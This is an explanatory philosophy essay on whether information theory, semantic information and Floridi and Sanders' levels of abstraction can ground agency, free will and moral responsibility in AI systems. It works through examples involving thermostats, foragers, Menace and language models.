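# Information-theoretic accounts of agency and the moral capacities of AI systems

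## Information, agency and moral capacity: the basic ideas

Information theory is the mathematics of how much the state of one thing reveals about the state of another. Shannon (1948) developed it in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* for telegraphs, telephones and television. Some philosophers and scientists now use it, together with the philosophy of information (the study of what information is and why it matters), to argue that an artificial system can be an agent, can have free will even if each of its states is fully determined by the one before, and can therefore have some moral capacities.

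In *Moral Agency in Silico*, Porter (2024) asked four language models whether a self-driving car should sacrifice its one passenger or two pedestrians. Porter then made the passenger the model's "mother", raised the number of pedestrians step by step, and finally asked each model to review its decisions and repair any inconsistency. If a model changes its verdict, we can ask whether it acted or merely ran a computation, whether it chose if the same prompt would always have produced the same verdict, and whether anyone could sensibly hold it accountable for what happens to the pedestrians.

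A language model is a very large formula that takes in a text and computes a probability for every word or piece of a word that might come next. A program picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. Shannon made English-like text on a similar principle, picking each word by how often it follows the one before, and got the run "attack on an English writer that the character of this". Training sets the numbers in the formula, called weights, which stay the same unless someone trains the model further. Fixed weights determine the probabilities for any given text, but the output also depends on which text comes in and on chance in the pick, unless the "temperature", which controls how much chance enters, is set to zero. Porter notes that at zero a model gives the same output for the same prompt. So when a model with fixed weights revises its verdict about its mother, it is using the same weights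 on a longer text.

One reason to use information theory here is that the older tests are hard to apply. There is no agreed way to check a machine for consciousness or an inner act of will, but anyone with enough records of inputs and outputs can estimate how much one depends on the other. The same formulas apply to neurons, relays and software, whether or not the system is deterministic.

### Bits, and a thermostat that carries 0.531 of them

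Suppose a room is cold half the time, and its thermostat has a 10% chance of being wrong whether the room is cold or not.

Entropy is the uncertainty of a variable, in bits:

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

To calculate entropy, we multiply the probability of each possible value by the logarithm of that probability, add up the results, and flip the sign. A fair coin has 1 bit of entropy, and so does the room. A room that is always cold has none. Shannon explained that the logarithm is used partly for convenience, because it makes storage add up the way people expect. Two relays together have four possible states and hold 2 bits, twice as many as a single relay, which has two states.

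Mutual information is the number of bits that knowing one variable removes from the uncertainty of another:

I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y)

The last term is the average uncertainty about X that remains after learning Y. When the thermostat reports "cold", the room is cold with probability 0.9, and the remaining uncertainty is −(0.9 log₂ 0.9 + 0.1 log₂ 0.1), or 0.469 bits. The remaining uncertainty is the same when it reports "warm". The thermostat's signal therefore carries 1 − 0.469 = 0.531 bits about the room.

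The figure is well below 0.9 bits, even though nine readings in ten are right, because the person reading the dial can't tell which ones are wrong. A thermostat with a loose needle that points at random would be right half the time by luck. Counting correct readings would give it half a bit, but its readings carry no information about the room, and the formula correctly gives zero.

Conditional mutual information is the same quantity for someone who already knows a third variable:

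I(X;Y|Z) = H(X|Z) − H(X|Y,Z)

Suppose a second thermostat, just as unreliable as the first but with independent errors, hangs beside it. Alone, the second thermostat carries 0.531 bits, but it adds only 0.211 bits once the first has been read, because the first already provides most of the same information. Arguments about autonomy need this kind of subtraction because they ask how much a system's own past reveals about what it does next, once we know what its surroundings were doing.

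Channel capacity, finally, is the most mutual information a channel can carry, over all ways of choosing its inputs:

C = max I(X;Y), taken over all input distributions p(x)

A channel here is anything whose output depends on an input, perhaps with some noise. For the thermostat, the maximum falls where cold and warm are equally likely, so its capacity is also 0.531 bits. In a room that is cold one day in ten, each reading carries only 0.211 bits. This matches the figure for the second thermostat because, after one report of "cold" or "warm", the odds on the room already stand at nine to one. The device is just as accurate in the new room, but there is less uncertainty for it to remove. Capacity is a property of the device, while mutual information also depends on the setting, so a claim about what a system *can* do has to be based on capacity.

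Suppose, in the car example, that half the prompts make the passenger the model's mother, and the model spares the passenger in exactly those cases. That detail and the verdict then have 1 bit of mutual information, nearly twice the thermostat's figure. But the figure would also be 1 bit if the verdict depended only on whether the prompt ended in a question mark, and half the prompts did. High mutual information shows that the output depends closely on the input, but a further premise is needed to establish that the input was a *reason* for the output. Both models could also be deterministic. The uncertainty in the calculation is about which prompt arrives, so a machine with no randomness can still carry as much information as its inputs contain.

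### Three things that go by the name of information

The thermostat example concerns only the quantity of information, not its meaning. Shannon called the meaning of messages irrelevant to the engineering problem, and Weaver pointed out in *Brief Excerpts from Warren Weaver’s Introduction* that a message full of meaning and pure nonsense can be exactly equivalent in information.

Information can also be a method of describing systems. In *Levellism and the Method of Abstraction*, Floridi and Sanders (2004) ask anyone describing a system to first declare a level of abstraction, the set of observable variables chosen for the description. In their wine example, a taster's level includes acidity and fruit, a buyer's includes maker, vintage and price, and a question that makes sense at one level may have no answer at the other. The method doesn't itself measure information in bits, but someone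 has to choose the variables before entropy can be calculated, and that choice affects the result. For example, a room has 1 bit of entropy when described as cold or warm, with both equally likely, and 3 bits when described by eight equally likely temperatures.

The boldest use of the concept of information concerns what exists and what has worth. In *On the Intrinsic Value of Information Objects and the Infosphere*, Floridi borrows from programming the idea of an information object, a package of properties together with rules for how the thing behaves. If chess players lose a wooden pawn, for example, they can put a cork on its square and continue the game, because the pawn that matters to them is a position and a few rules about moving. Floridi argues that every entity, considered simply as an information object, has some minimal moral worth and may deserve some respect. He adds that this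 concept should not be confused with the quantitative concept of information.

The thermostat with the loose needle shows how different these three ideas are. Its signal carries 0 bits, but the same observables still describe it just as well, and if Floridi is right, it has kept whatever minimal worth it had when it worked. An argument may depend on one of these ideas but draw its credibility from another. For example, it can start with Shannon's theorems, which are mathematics, and end with a verdict on moral standing that depends entirely on Floridi's ethics, which is contested enough that his own paper answers five objections to it. Porter's argument draws on Shannon, Floridi and Daniel Dennett, so the steps from one to the next deserve a close look.

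### Agents, and what they can answer for

The word "agent" can also shift in meaning. *Comparative Perspectives on Agency* (Facal 2026) reports on a symposium held in May 2026 because AI researchers often speak of agents without presupposing any subjectivity or serious moral responsibility, while philosophers typically mean members of a moral community. *Can AI systems have free will?* (List 2025) quotes a leading AI textbook that describes agents as things that receive percepts from the environment and perform actions. A thermostat fits this description. List's own notion of an *intentional* agent also requires goal-directed action based on states such as beliefs and desires.

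Most of these definitions share a minimal core, which is that an agent acts on its surroundings in pursuit of a goal. What to add to that core depends on the question. At the symposium, the philosopher Jeff Sebo distinguished three kinds of agency: minimal agency, which is roughly the core plus some adaptive autonomy; agency with beliefs and intentions; and rational agency, which involves the ability to revise beliefs and desires in light of reasons. He tied moral status and responsibility to the richer kinds. Dung's *Understanding Artificial Agency* scores systems separately on goal-directedness, autonomy, efficacy, planning and the ability to act for reasons, rather than ranking them on a single scale, so a system can be strong in one respect and weak in another. Dung observes that ChatGPT, unlike an animal, starts acting only when someone prompts it.

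A moral agent can be a source of morally good or bad action, and a moral patient can be wronged or benefited for its own sake. An adult human is both, while a newborn baby is a patient but not yet an agent. Most people don't count a thermostat as a patient, since smashing one ordinarily wrongs only its owner, though Floridi's ethics would give it a modest moral claim.

Floridi and Sanders's *On the Morality of Artificial Agents* (2004) separates being a moral agent from being responsible, and allows for moral agents that have no free will or mental states. It calls an agent accountable if it is the source of a moral action, whether or not it deserves praise or blame, and morally responsible if it is a fitting target of praise or blame for the action. Other writers do not distinguish the two. *Artificial agency consciousness and the criteria for moral agency*, for instance, treats accountability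 as a matter of praise and censure, and concludes that it makes sense only for conscious beings, who can feel pride and shame. The two papers disagree partly because they use "accountability" differently.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012) lists three conditions for responsibility that most analyses share. The person must have a causal connection to the outcome, be able to know and consider the likely consequences, and be free to act one way or another. Suppose the thermostat misreads a freezing room, leaves the heating off, and the tenant falls ill. The thermostat meets only the causal condition, and people would blame the landlord or the manufacturer instead. Brey (2014) proposes calling such artefacts "moral factors", components of a network that have moral implications, rather than moral agents. The language model is harder to classify.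 It can describe the consequences of each option at length, which is at least some evidence that it meets the knowledge condition, though the strength of that evidence depends on how it produces the text. If the model is deterministic, it seems unable to meet the freedom condition unless freedom is compatible with determinism.

### Compatibilism and the intentional stance

Compatibilism is the view that free will can exist even if earlier events determine every later one. List cites a survey in which almost 60% of professional philosophers described themselves as compatibilists. Part of the view's appeal is that everyday judgements of freedom don't seem to depend on physics. A court treats a planned crime differently from harm done by a sleepwalker, even though the laws of nature govern both. Compatibilists disagree about whether a free agent needs the ability to do otherwise. Dennett, in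 some of his work, used Martin Luther's "I can do no other" as an example of a free act without alternatives; List replies that Luther could have recanted, but only by abandoning his values. Both sides have to explain why a thermostat isn't free, since its reading and setting determine whether it switches on and nobody is coercing it. A common answer is that it lacks reasons-responsiveness, the capacity to recognise reasons and to act on them across a range of circumstances. Compatibilism removes determinism as an objection to free will in a language model at temperature zero, but it does the same for the thermostat, so the model would also need to have whatever the thermostat lacks.

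The intentional stance is Dennett's name for predicting a system by treating it as acting on beliefs and desires. It is useful with chess programs because hardly anyone could predict a move from the circuitry, but assuming that the program wants to capture the queen often works. In a definition that List quotes, Dennett counts as an intentional system anything "usefully and voluminously predictable from the intentional stance". Saying that a thermostat believes the room is cold and wants it warm correctly predicts that the heating will go on, but a sentence about a switch and a temperature predicts this equally well. The talk of belief adds almost nothing, so it is doubtful that the thermostat is "voluminously" predictable in this way. Dung dismisses a pocket calculator on similar grounds, since ascribing to it the goal of calculating correctly adds no predictive value. Yet Dung also counts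 a system as minimally goal-directed if it aims for some state in many kinds of situation and maintains it against disturbance, and a thermostat fits this description except for the "many kinds".

List finds Dennett's definition too dependent on the interpreter, and treats the success of the stance as evidence of agency instead. Similarly, a driving licence is evidence that someone can drive but isn't the ability itself. List's reading seems better for moral purposes, because it allows that a system may look like an agent over some range of cases without being one. Language models may be an example. List notes the objection that they may answer inconsistently when the prompt or the user changes, which would count against stable beliefs. Information theory alone can't settle whether a system is an agent, because someone who credits the thermostat with a belief and someone who sees only a switch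 will calculate the same 0.531 bits. For the model in Porter's dilemma, better evidence would be whether a preference ascribed to it from a few verdicts predicts its verdicts in new dilemmas and in reworded versions of the old ones.

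## Whether a quantity of information can carry meaning

Shannon had a practical reason for leaving meaning out. In 1948 he described the engineer's problem as reproducing at one place a message selected at another, and a telegraph has to do this equally well for a declaration of war and a grocery order. His measure therefore depends only on how probable each message is. Suppose every prompt in the car dilemma included one extra detail, drawn from eight equally likely ones, among them "the passenger is your mother" and "this is case number 7". Each of these two details would carry log₂ 8 = 3 bits, though only the first might be a moral reason.

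The formula can rank details in the wrong order of importance. A misspelling that appears in one prompt in a thousand carries about 10 bits. If every prompt mentions that somebody is going to die, that fact carries no bits, because it removes no uncertainty. A thermostat with crossed wires that reports "warm" in nine out of ten cold rooms and "cold" in nine out of ten warm ones still carries 0.531 bits about the room, since anyone who knew about the wires could use it as well as a normal one.

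An argument from bits to moral reasons therefore needs a theory of meaning. Changing the unit of information doesn't provide one. *Forget BIT, It is All about TOKEN* (2025) proposes the token, the word or piece of a word that a language model handles, as the basic unit of a "semantic information theory", but its core quantities still include entropy and mutual information. Weaver nonetheless thought that the engineering theory might matter for meaning, and several philosophers and physicists have tried to show how.

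### Possible worlds and truth

Yehoshua Bar-Hillel and Rudolf Carnap made the first detailed attempt in 1952. Their idea was that a sentence says more if it rules out more possibilities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Semantic Conceptions of Information* (2005) gives their two measures, in which p(s) is the probability that the sentence s is true before we have any evidence:

cont(s) = 1 − p(s)

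inf(s) = log₂ [1 / (1 − cont(s))] = −log₂ p(s)

If the only open questions are whether the passenger lives and whether the pedestrians live, there are four possible worlds, which we can treat as equally likely. "The passenger lives" is true in two of them, so its content is 0.5 and it carries 1 bit. "The passenger lives and the pedestrians die" is true in only one, so its content is 0.75 and it carries 2 bits.

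"The passenger lives and the passenger dies" is true in no possible world. Its content is therefore 1, the maximum, and its information in bits is infinite, which makes contradictions the most informative sentences. Bar-Hillel and Carnap accepted this result, writing that such a sentence is "too informative to be true". Sentences that are true in every world carry 0 bits. Any valid argument can be rewritten as a sentence of that kind, which seems to imply that we never learn anything by deduction. This is a problem for ethics, because much of ethics consists of noticing what our principles already imply. By these measures, a language model that gave Porter contradictory verdicts would have said something infinitely informative, and working out that the verdicts conflict would yield no information.

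To calculate either of Bar-Hillel and Carnap's measures of semantic information, we have to know in which possible worlds a sentence is true, and knowing that is a large part of knowing what the sentence means. Their measures quantify the information in a sentence that already has a meaning, but they don't explain how a string of marks comes to have one.

Floridi avoids the paradox by adding truth. He defines semantic information as data that are well-formed, meaningful and truthful, and measures informativeness as

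ι = 1 − Θ²

where Θ is the distance between a statement and a fully accurate description of the situation. Θ is 0 for a perfect description, 1 for a sentence that is true whatever happens, and −1 for a contradiction, so the last two both score 0. Bório de Medeiros (2026), in *Floridi’s Semantic Information Revisited*, points out that Floridi stipulates these end points and doesn't derive them from anything more basic.

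The usual objection is that falsehoods can be informative. If exactly 200 guests are coming to a party, a caterer is better off hearing the false "201" than the true "between 100 and 200". Floridi replies that being informative is different from being information, a distinction that Bório de Medeiros considers unstable. Lundgren argues that the definition also leads to versions of the liar paradox, in which sentences are information if and only if they are not.

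I shouldn't rest much of a moral argument on a paradox about odd sentences. Andrea Scarantino and Gualtiero Piccinini raise a third, more serious objection.

They argue that organisms often act on misinformation, and that we need to mention the misinformation to explain what the organisms do. Likewise, a driver who swerves to avoid a shop dummy she mistakes for a child acts for a reason, and we judge her by that reason, although on Floridi's definition she had no information that a child was there. His definition also requires data to be meaningful, so it can't by itself explain what makes data meaningful to a machine.

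### Meaning from a learned role

Fred Dretske tried to build meaning out of information without assuming a mind that interprets it. As Dretske (1983), in *Précis of Knowledge and the Flow of Information*, summarises his 1981 book, a signal r carries the information that s is F if and only if

P(s is F | r, k) = 1, while P(s is F | k) < 1

where k is whatever the receiver already knows. A fuel gauge carries the information that some petrol is left only if, given the reading, there must be some. The thermostat that is right nine times in ten carries 0.531 bits about the room, but by this standard it never carries the information *that the room is cold*.

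One reason for requiring a probability of 1 is that a copy of a copy should preserve the original information. If the threshold were 0.9, two links in a chain could each pass at 0.91 while the chain as a whole fell to about 0.83, so each link would carry the information but the chain would not. Dretske treats background conditions, such as a gauge's working spring, as fixed, so that far-fetched possibilities don't prevent the gauge from carrying information. *Probability and information* (1983), a commentary published with the précis, objects that some errors persist whatever we do, so a theory of observation has to treat them as irreducibly probabilistic.

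Information in this sense can't be false, so Dretske needs another way to explain false beliefs. He proposes that an internal state acquires, through learning, the role of carrying a certain piece of information, which becomes its content. When a child learns to recognise cats, for example, a state in her brain acquires the role of indicating them. If a small dog at dusk triggers the same state, she falsely believes that she is seeing a cat. Training also shapes a language model's internal states, so this account allows that those states might have content too.

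However, if small dogs sometimes trigger the state, it is unclear why it means "cat" rather than "cat or small dog at dusk", in which case the child made no mistake. Philosophers call this the disjunction problem. Jerry Fodor answers that the state means "cat" because dogs wouldn't trigger it unless cats did, but cats would trigger it even if dogs didn't. This answer is harder to apply to a language model, because a state that responds to "mother" may track mothers, the word itself, or the words that usually follow it, and these go together in the training text. The difference matters morally because a mother, unlike the word "mother", may be a reason to swerve.

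### Information that keeps a system going

In *Semantic information, autonomous agency, and nonequilibrium statistical physics*, Kolchinsky and Wolpert (2018) judge whether information has meaning by what it does for a system now, regardless of history. They count a system's information about its surroundings as semantic if the system needs it to keep existing.

To find it, they first choose a system X, an environment Y and a length of time τ. They also choose a viability function V, which measures how well the system is holding together at the end. Their own choice is negative entropy, V = −H(X_τ). A living bacterium occupies a tiny fraction of the ways its atoms could be arranged, so if we are very uncertain about its state, it is probably dead. They then compare what actually happens with what would happen if the system and its environment started in the same range of states as before,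 but with the correlation between them scrambled:

ΔV = V(actual) − V(scrambled)

If we swap rocks between fields, they crumble no faster over the next year. A hurricane moved to another patch of warm ocean persists about as well. But a bird that has hidden its winter food is likely to die if we move it to a forest chosen at random, because the match between its memory and the old forest was keeping it alive.

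The comparison shows that some of the information mattered, but not how much. Kolchinsky and Wolpert therefore also scramble it partially, by merging states of the environment so that the system can no longer tell them apart. The amount of semantic information is the smallest amount of mutual information that leaves viability unchanged:

S = min I(X₀;Y₀), taken over all partial scramblings that preserve V

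This example uses the probability of survival as the viability function, which they mention as an alternative to negative entropy. Food is on the left or the right with equal probability. A forager survives with probability 0.9 if it finds the food and 0.3 if it doesn't. With a scrambled signal, the forager finds the food half the time, so it survives with probability 0.6.

| Forager | Bits about the food | Survival | Survival when scrambled | Value of the information |
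|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate signal | 1 | 0.90 | 0.60 | +0.30 |
| Signal right nine times in ten | 0.531 | 0.84 | 0.60 | +0.24 |
| Accurate signal, but goes the wrong way | 1 | 0.30 | 0.60 | −0.30 |

If the first forager also knows which of eight equally likely colours the berries are, it has 4 bits of information about its surroundings. Only 1 bit is semantic, because scrambling the 3 bits about colour would not affect its survival. The third forager shows how a system can get things wrong on this account. It has as many bits as the first, and all of them affect its survival, but it would be better off without them.

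In Kolchinsky and Wolpert's model, food lies in one of five places in a row, and the agent starts in the middle with log₂ 5, or 2.32, bits of information, enough to know exactly where the food is. But the agent can eat anything within one step, so it makes no difference which of the three middle places holds the food. Merging those places leaves three possibilities, with probabilities 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2, which gives 1.37 bits of semantic information.

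A second version of the measure covers the information a system acquires over time. It scrambles I(Y_t; X_{t+1} | X_t), the information that the environment adds about the system's next state once we know the system's present state. Sowinski, Carroll-Nellenback and colleagues (2023), in *Semantic information in a model of resource gathering agents*, applied this idea to a simulated forager that burns fuel as it moves and steers towards any food it detects. They added noise to its sense of direction, running 10,000 simulations at each of 200 noise levels. The noise hardly affected how long the forager lived until it passed a threshold, beyond which lifetimes fell sharply. The forager's most precise directional information was therefore meaningless in Kolchinsky and Wolpert's sense, because an approximate heading kept it alive about as long.

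It is debatable how far this kind of meaning belongs to the system itself. Kolchinsky and Wolpert (2018) criticise theories in which an outside observer assigns the system a goal, yet they concede that in their own theory the scientist chooses the viability function. They suggest that researchers might one day derive it from the system's own dynamics. Bartlett, Eckford and colleagues (2025), including Kolchinsky, describe viability in *The Physics of Life* as an emergent property of those dynamics. The choice of function may not matter much for a bacterium, because most reasonable functions will give roughly the same time of death, but it matters much more for a machine.

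### What survival would mean for a language model

If the system is the file of weights, nothing a user types changes it. Scrambling every prompt would leave the file intact, so the model would have no semantic information about its users, much like the rock in the field.

If the system is instead one running conversation, it lasts as long as the user keeps writing, and information about what holds the user's attention becomes meaningful. Over a year, we might look at whether the model stays in service. A company would soon withdraw a model whose answers had nothing to do with the questions, so on this reading a great deal of what the model picks up from prompts would be semantic information. But the company does most of the maintenance, and much of what keeps the model in service is information the company has about it. Kolchinsky and Wolpert mention a similar arrangement, an artificial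 pancreas that measures a person's blood sugar and delivers insulin, where the crucial information flows from the person to the device.

The amount of semantic information we attribute to a system can range from none to a great deal, depending on where we draw its boundary and how long we wait. Kolchinsky and Wolpert suggest choosing the boundary and timescale that give the most semantic information, and treating a system as an autonomous agent to the extent that it has a lot. That would make the choice less arbitrary, but the system picked out this way may not be the one we want to hold accountable.

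Even a clear need to persist wouldn't by itself give a system moral reasons. The location of its seeds is meaningful to a bird, but a neighbouring bird's hunger is not, unless it affects the first bird's chances of survival. Pedestrians' lives would be meaningful to a self-driving car only insofar as hitting them might damage the car or get it scrapped.

Self-sacrifice is an even harder case. A woman on a sinking ship learns that a child has no place in the lifeboat, and gives up her own. What she learned affects her survival, so it counts as semantic information, but its value is negative, as it is for the forager that goes the wrong way. Kolchinsky and Wolpert call such behaviour "pathological", which is a reasonable description of a bacterium that swims away from food but would be a perverse one of the woman. To get from viability to moral reasons, we have to add that other people's lives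 count too, and the theory gives no grounds for adding it. Viability may be more relevant to whether something can be a moral patient, since a system that can fail to survive has at least something to lose. But bacteria can fail to survive too, and few people think we wrong them by killing them.

### Meaning for the system itself

In *Information, Ethics, and Computers* (2004), Stahl argued that computers of the time were not moral agents. He used the textbook definition of information as data with meaning, and argued that moral decisions require information, whereas computers process only data. In his example, someone pushes an old lady off the pavement and into the street. Whether this was wrong may depend on whether a reckless skater was heading for her, whether she had asked for a push, or whether a lorry was coming. Countless other facts might matter, and no algorithm can identify in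 advance which ones do. People can tell because they grow up among others for whom such things have significance. Stahl therefore doubted that a computer would soon pass a "Moral Turing Test", in which a questioner tries to tell a machine from a human in a conversation about morality.

Stahl's doubts about the test look weaker now. A current language model asked about the old lady will readily mention the skater, the lorry and the pusher's intentions. It learned to do this from a vast amount of human writing, without anyone listing the relevant facts. Stahl thought such learning was more promising than programming from the top down, but he also thought that grasping meaning required a body, emotions and a life shared with others. Language models can often pick out the relevant facts without meeting those conditions. So either the conditions aren't necessary for grasping meaning, or picking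 out the relevant facts isn't enough to show it. Stahl allowed for the second possibility when he wrote that even if a computer passed the test, its moral status would need further debate.

Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, gives the second answer. Philosophers use "intentionality" for the way a thought is *about* something. Keshet calls intentionality intrinsic if the state has meaning for the subject who is in it, and derived if the meaning comes from outside interpreters. Someone who thinks "There is a dog in the yard" when there is no dog is mistaken, whereas a thermometer that wrongly shows 22°C is only malfunctioning, because its reading is about the temperature only for the people who designed it and use it. Dretske, by contrast, saw traces of intentionality even in thermometers and thought they differ from us only in degree. Keshet argues that moral responsibility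 requires commitments, that commitments require intrinsic intentionality, and that language models built on the transformer, the standard design, have only the derived kind.

Keshet argues in part that training rewards a model for predicting the next token, which captures regularities in language and not truth or understanding. This is weak evidence, because what a system is trained to do doesn't settle what abilities it develops along the way. Natural selection favours reproduction, yet it produced brains that understand things. Keshet's better point is that a model trained only on text connects words with other words and never with the things they refer to, such as dogs. Models that also process images or sound are a partial exception, though Keshet cites evidence that they still rely too heavily on text. But dogs did affect the text, because people saw them and wrote about them. On Dretske's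 copying principle, information can pass down a chain like this if every link is reliable, a condition that text from the internet is unlikely to meet.

Functionalists, who define a mental state by its causes and effects, would say that a state in a language model is a thought about a dog if it plays the right role, whatever the system is made of. Keshet replies that matching a person's inputs and outputs doesn't make a system's states meaningful for it. That may be true, but most functionalists also care about how the internal states affect one another, so the dispute depends partly on what happens inside the model.

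In *Representation in large language models*, Yetman (2025) proposes four conditions that together are enough for an internal state to represent something. The state must carry mutual information about the thing, the system must be able to exploit that information, doing so must enable robust behaviour related to the thing, and the state must play a causal role in producing that behaviour. A street map of Toronto meets these conditions for someone who navigates by it, but not for someone who uses it to mop up spilled milk. Someone who consistently holds the map upside down and gets lost is still using a representation. Yetman argues that language models' behaviour depends partly on representations, and that memorisation and a sort of randomised look-up table can't explain all of it.

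In Porter's dilemma, a researcher could look for a state inside the model that tracks whether the passenger is its "mother", change that state while leaving the prompt alone, and see whether the verdict shifts as it would for a stranger. If it did, across many rewordings, the model would be using a representation of that detail. Yetman takes no position on whether such states represent the world or only features of text, or on whether they amount to beliefs or understanding. A functionalist could then examine how the state interacts with the rest of the model. Keshet would still ask whether the state means anything *to* the model, and if this experiment didn't answer that question, it is hard to see which one would. Even if the state did mean something to the model, that wouldn't establish moral responsibility, because a dog presumably has thoughts that mean something to it, and nobody holds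 it morally responsible for chasing a cat.

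## Agents defined by a level of abstraction

Floridi and Sanders tried to define agents using only what an observer can record about a system, without settling what a machine's states mean to it. Their definition has three conditions, all of which depend on the variables the observer chooses, so the same program can be an agent under one description but not under another. They build on this definition to test whether an agent is morally good or evil, using a threshold on the same variables.

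### From variables to levels

The Method of Abstraction starts with a typed variable, which is a name together with the set of values it may take. Floridi and Sanders give the example of a variable h whose values are fractions. A typed variable becomes an observable when someone states which feature of a system it represents. If researchers in Oxford use h for a person's height in feet and colleagues in Rome use it for height in metres, they have the same typed variable but different observables, and they will record different numbers for the same person.

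A level of abstraction is a finite, non-empty set of observables. *On the Morality of Artificial Agents* also calls this set an interface, and it is all that the observer sees of the system. The observer then adds a rule for which combinations of values can occur. At a crossroads with four traffic lights, for example, the observables alone would allow all four lights to be green, but the rule excludes this. Floridi and Sanders call such a rule the system's behaviour at that level.

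We can also move between levels. A traffic light has one of three colours at a coarse level and an exact wavelength at a finer one, where each colour corresponds to a band of wavelengths. Floridi and Sanders call a linked set of levels a gradient of abstraction, and require the rules at different levels to agree:

p_j ⇒ P_R(p_i)

Here p_i is the rule at the coarser level, P_R(p_i) is the same rule translated into the finer level's variables, and p_j is the finer level's own rule. The translated rule must permit everything the finer rule permits. For example, if the coarser rule forbids four green lights, the finer rule must forbid four wavelengths in the green band.

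The choice of level can make an orderly system look random. Suppose we watch a chess game but can see only each piece's column. A rook that moves up its column seems to stay still, a bishop's move looks like a rook's move sideways, and a piece that enters an occupied column sometimes captures and sometimes doesn't, for no visible reason. Floridi and Sanders describe the result as an almost random game. Someone who can see only the rows has similar trouble, but the two records together are enough to reconstruct every move.

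### Three conditions for being an agent

For Floridi and Sanders, an agent is a system of states and transitions between states that meets three conditions at a stated level:

- Interactivity: it responds to a stimulus by changing state.
- Autonomy: it can change state without a stimulus.
- Adaptability: it can change the transition rules by which it changes state.

A rock isn't interactive if we watch it for ten seconds from ten metres away. If we watch it for longer and in more detail, we see it absorb sunlight by day, give off the heat at night and slowly erode, so it is interactive. A pendulum is autonomous if the level of abstraction leaves out gravity and air resistance, because it then swings with no visible cause. Floridi and Sanders write that it becomes adaptable if we include air resistance, and interactive if we also record its whistling in the air. They don't say so, but a whistling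 pendulum seems to meet all three conditions, which suggests that the conditions are too easy to meet.

In *The Ethics of Information*, Floridi (2013) compares several things at a single level of abstraction, that of thirty seconds of ordinary video. At this level, a postbox is only interactive, a pendulum is only autonomous, the solar system is autonomous and adaptable, a thermostat is interactive and adaptable, and a person is all three. The thermostat's adaptability is hard to explain, since it switches the heating on and off by a fixed rule. A few pages later, Floridi describes a hospital thermostat that monitors patients as well as the temperature, and classifies it as neither autonomous nor adaptable.

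Suppose the device in the hospital example changes colour when conditions around it change, and the observer records only the colour. Floridi counts the device as autonomous at this level. If the observer also records the conditions, the device counts as interactive and no longer as autonomous. A system can therefore gain autonomy because the observer has left out the cause of its behaviour. Noise can have the same effect. A thermostat that is wrong one time in ten will sometimes change its reading when the room hasn't changed, so it would seem more autonomous than one that is always right.

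Floridi's main example of adaptability is Menace, a machine that the computer scientist Donald Michie built from matchboxes to play noughts and crosses. It has 304 boxes, one for each position it can face, and each box contains coloured beads that stand for possible moves. To make a move, the operator picks a bead at random from the box for the current position. If Menace loses, the operator removes the beads picked during the game. After a draw, the operator puts back two beads of the same colour for each one picked, and after a win, four. After enough games, Menace stops losing.

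Someone who watches one game sees Menace respond to its opponent with moves that the opponent's play doesn't determine. Floridi calls it interactive and autonomous at this level, but one game isn't enough to tell whether it learns. Someone who watches a tournament sees the way it chooses moves change, so at that level it is also adaptable and therefore an agent. But someone who can see the beads and the operator's instructions sees that the operator has followed one fixed rule for updating the boxes throughout, so at that level Menace isn't adaptable and therefore isn't an agent.

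Menace moves only after its opponent has moved, but Floridi seems to count it as autonomous because its choices look random. This is a looser standard than changing state without a stimulus. Floridi also says that a system may be adaptable if it stores its transition rules in its own observable state, which is in tension with his denial that Menace is adaptable once we can see that its rule depends on the state of its boxes. It is unclear which remark applies to a program that keeps its own instructions as text, as some systems built on language models do.

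### A language model at four levels

The verdicts below follow the strict wording, on which a change is autonomous only if no stimulus prompts it.

| What the observer records | Interactive | Autonomous | Adaptable |
|---|---|---|---|
| One computation: text in, probabilities out | Yes | No | No |
| A conversation: messages and complete replies | Yes | No | Yes |
| A tool-using loop: requests, tool results and actions, but not the stored notes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
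| The same loop before and after retraining, but not the training code | Yes | Yes | Yes |

In a single computation, the model produces different probabilities for different texts, so it is interactive if we treat its output as its state. It is not autonomous, because it does nothing until it receives a text, and it is not adaptable, because its weights do not change. This puts it in the same class as the postbox. By the looser standard that Floridi applies to Menace, the model would be autonomous when it picks the next word at random, but not when the temperature is set to zero.

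A conversation is different because earlier messages affect later replies. After a user explains the rules of an invented card game, the model will answer a question about a hand of cards differently than it would have before, so the rule that connects messages to replies seems to have changed. But an observer who records the whole text the model receives each time sees only fixed weights applied to a longer text, as in Porter's dilemma. As with Menace, the adaptability disappears when we see more of the mechanism.

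Whether a conversation is autonomous depends on how finely we record it. The model replies only after receiving a message, so each complete reply is a response to a stimulus. But if we record each word separately, we see the model produce hundreds of them after the user has stopped typing, much as a pendulum keeps swinging after a push. The same conversation therefore meets all three conditions when recorded word by word.

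In a tool-using loop, a program carries out actions the model requests, such as searching the web or editing a file, and feeds the results back to the model. The system may also keep notes for later steps. After one request, it can change state many times. Some changes respond to tool results, but others, such as revising a plan, follow only from what the system has already done, so it is autonomous even on the strict wording. Suppose it writes a note that a website is unreliable and avoids the site the next day. An observer who can't see the notes will conclude that the system's rule has changed, while one who can will say that a fixed program has read a different file. If the note is an instruction, such as "always check two sources", Floridi's remarks about stored rules support opposite conclusions.

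Retraining changes the weights, which stayed fixed in the other three cases. If a company trains the model on its past conversations, those interactions change how it turns texts into replies. This is the clearest case of adaptability in the table. But an observer who can also see the training code will find a fixed procedure for updating the weights, like the instructions for Menace's beads. People also choose the data and decide when to retrain, so the thing that adapts may be the company together with its model. Floridi accepts companies as agents, but a user who asks whether the model is an agent is probably not asking about the company.

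*Ethics of Designing Artificial Agents* (2008) distinguishes programs controlled by unmodifiable, modifiable and fully modifiable tables. It argues that we can tell an agent with an unmodifiable table apart from a human if we take the designer's view and not just the user's. Fixed weights are much like a very large unmodifiable table, so a user may see adaptability in a conversation where the designer would not.

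Adding memory to a system or retraining it changes what it can do, whereas hiding the notes or the code changes only what the observer knows. It makes sense for a verdict about agency to depend on what the system can do, but it is much less clear why the verdict should depend on what the observer knows.

### Whether agency belongs to the system or the description

The main objection to defining agents by a level of abstraction is that agency then seems to belong to the description and not to the system. Floridi and Sanders contrast a "commercial" view of software, in which users can't read the code, with an "open source" view, in which they can. A program that learns is an agent on the commercial view but not on the open-source view. A company could therefore turn an agent into a non-agent by publishing the code, without changing the program. Licences and trade secrets would also help determine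 which programs are agents.

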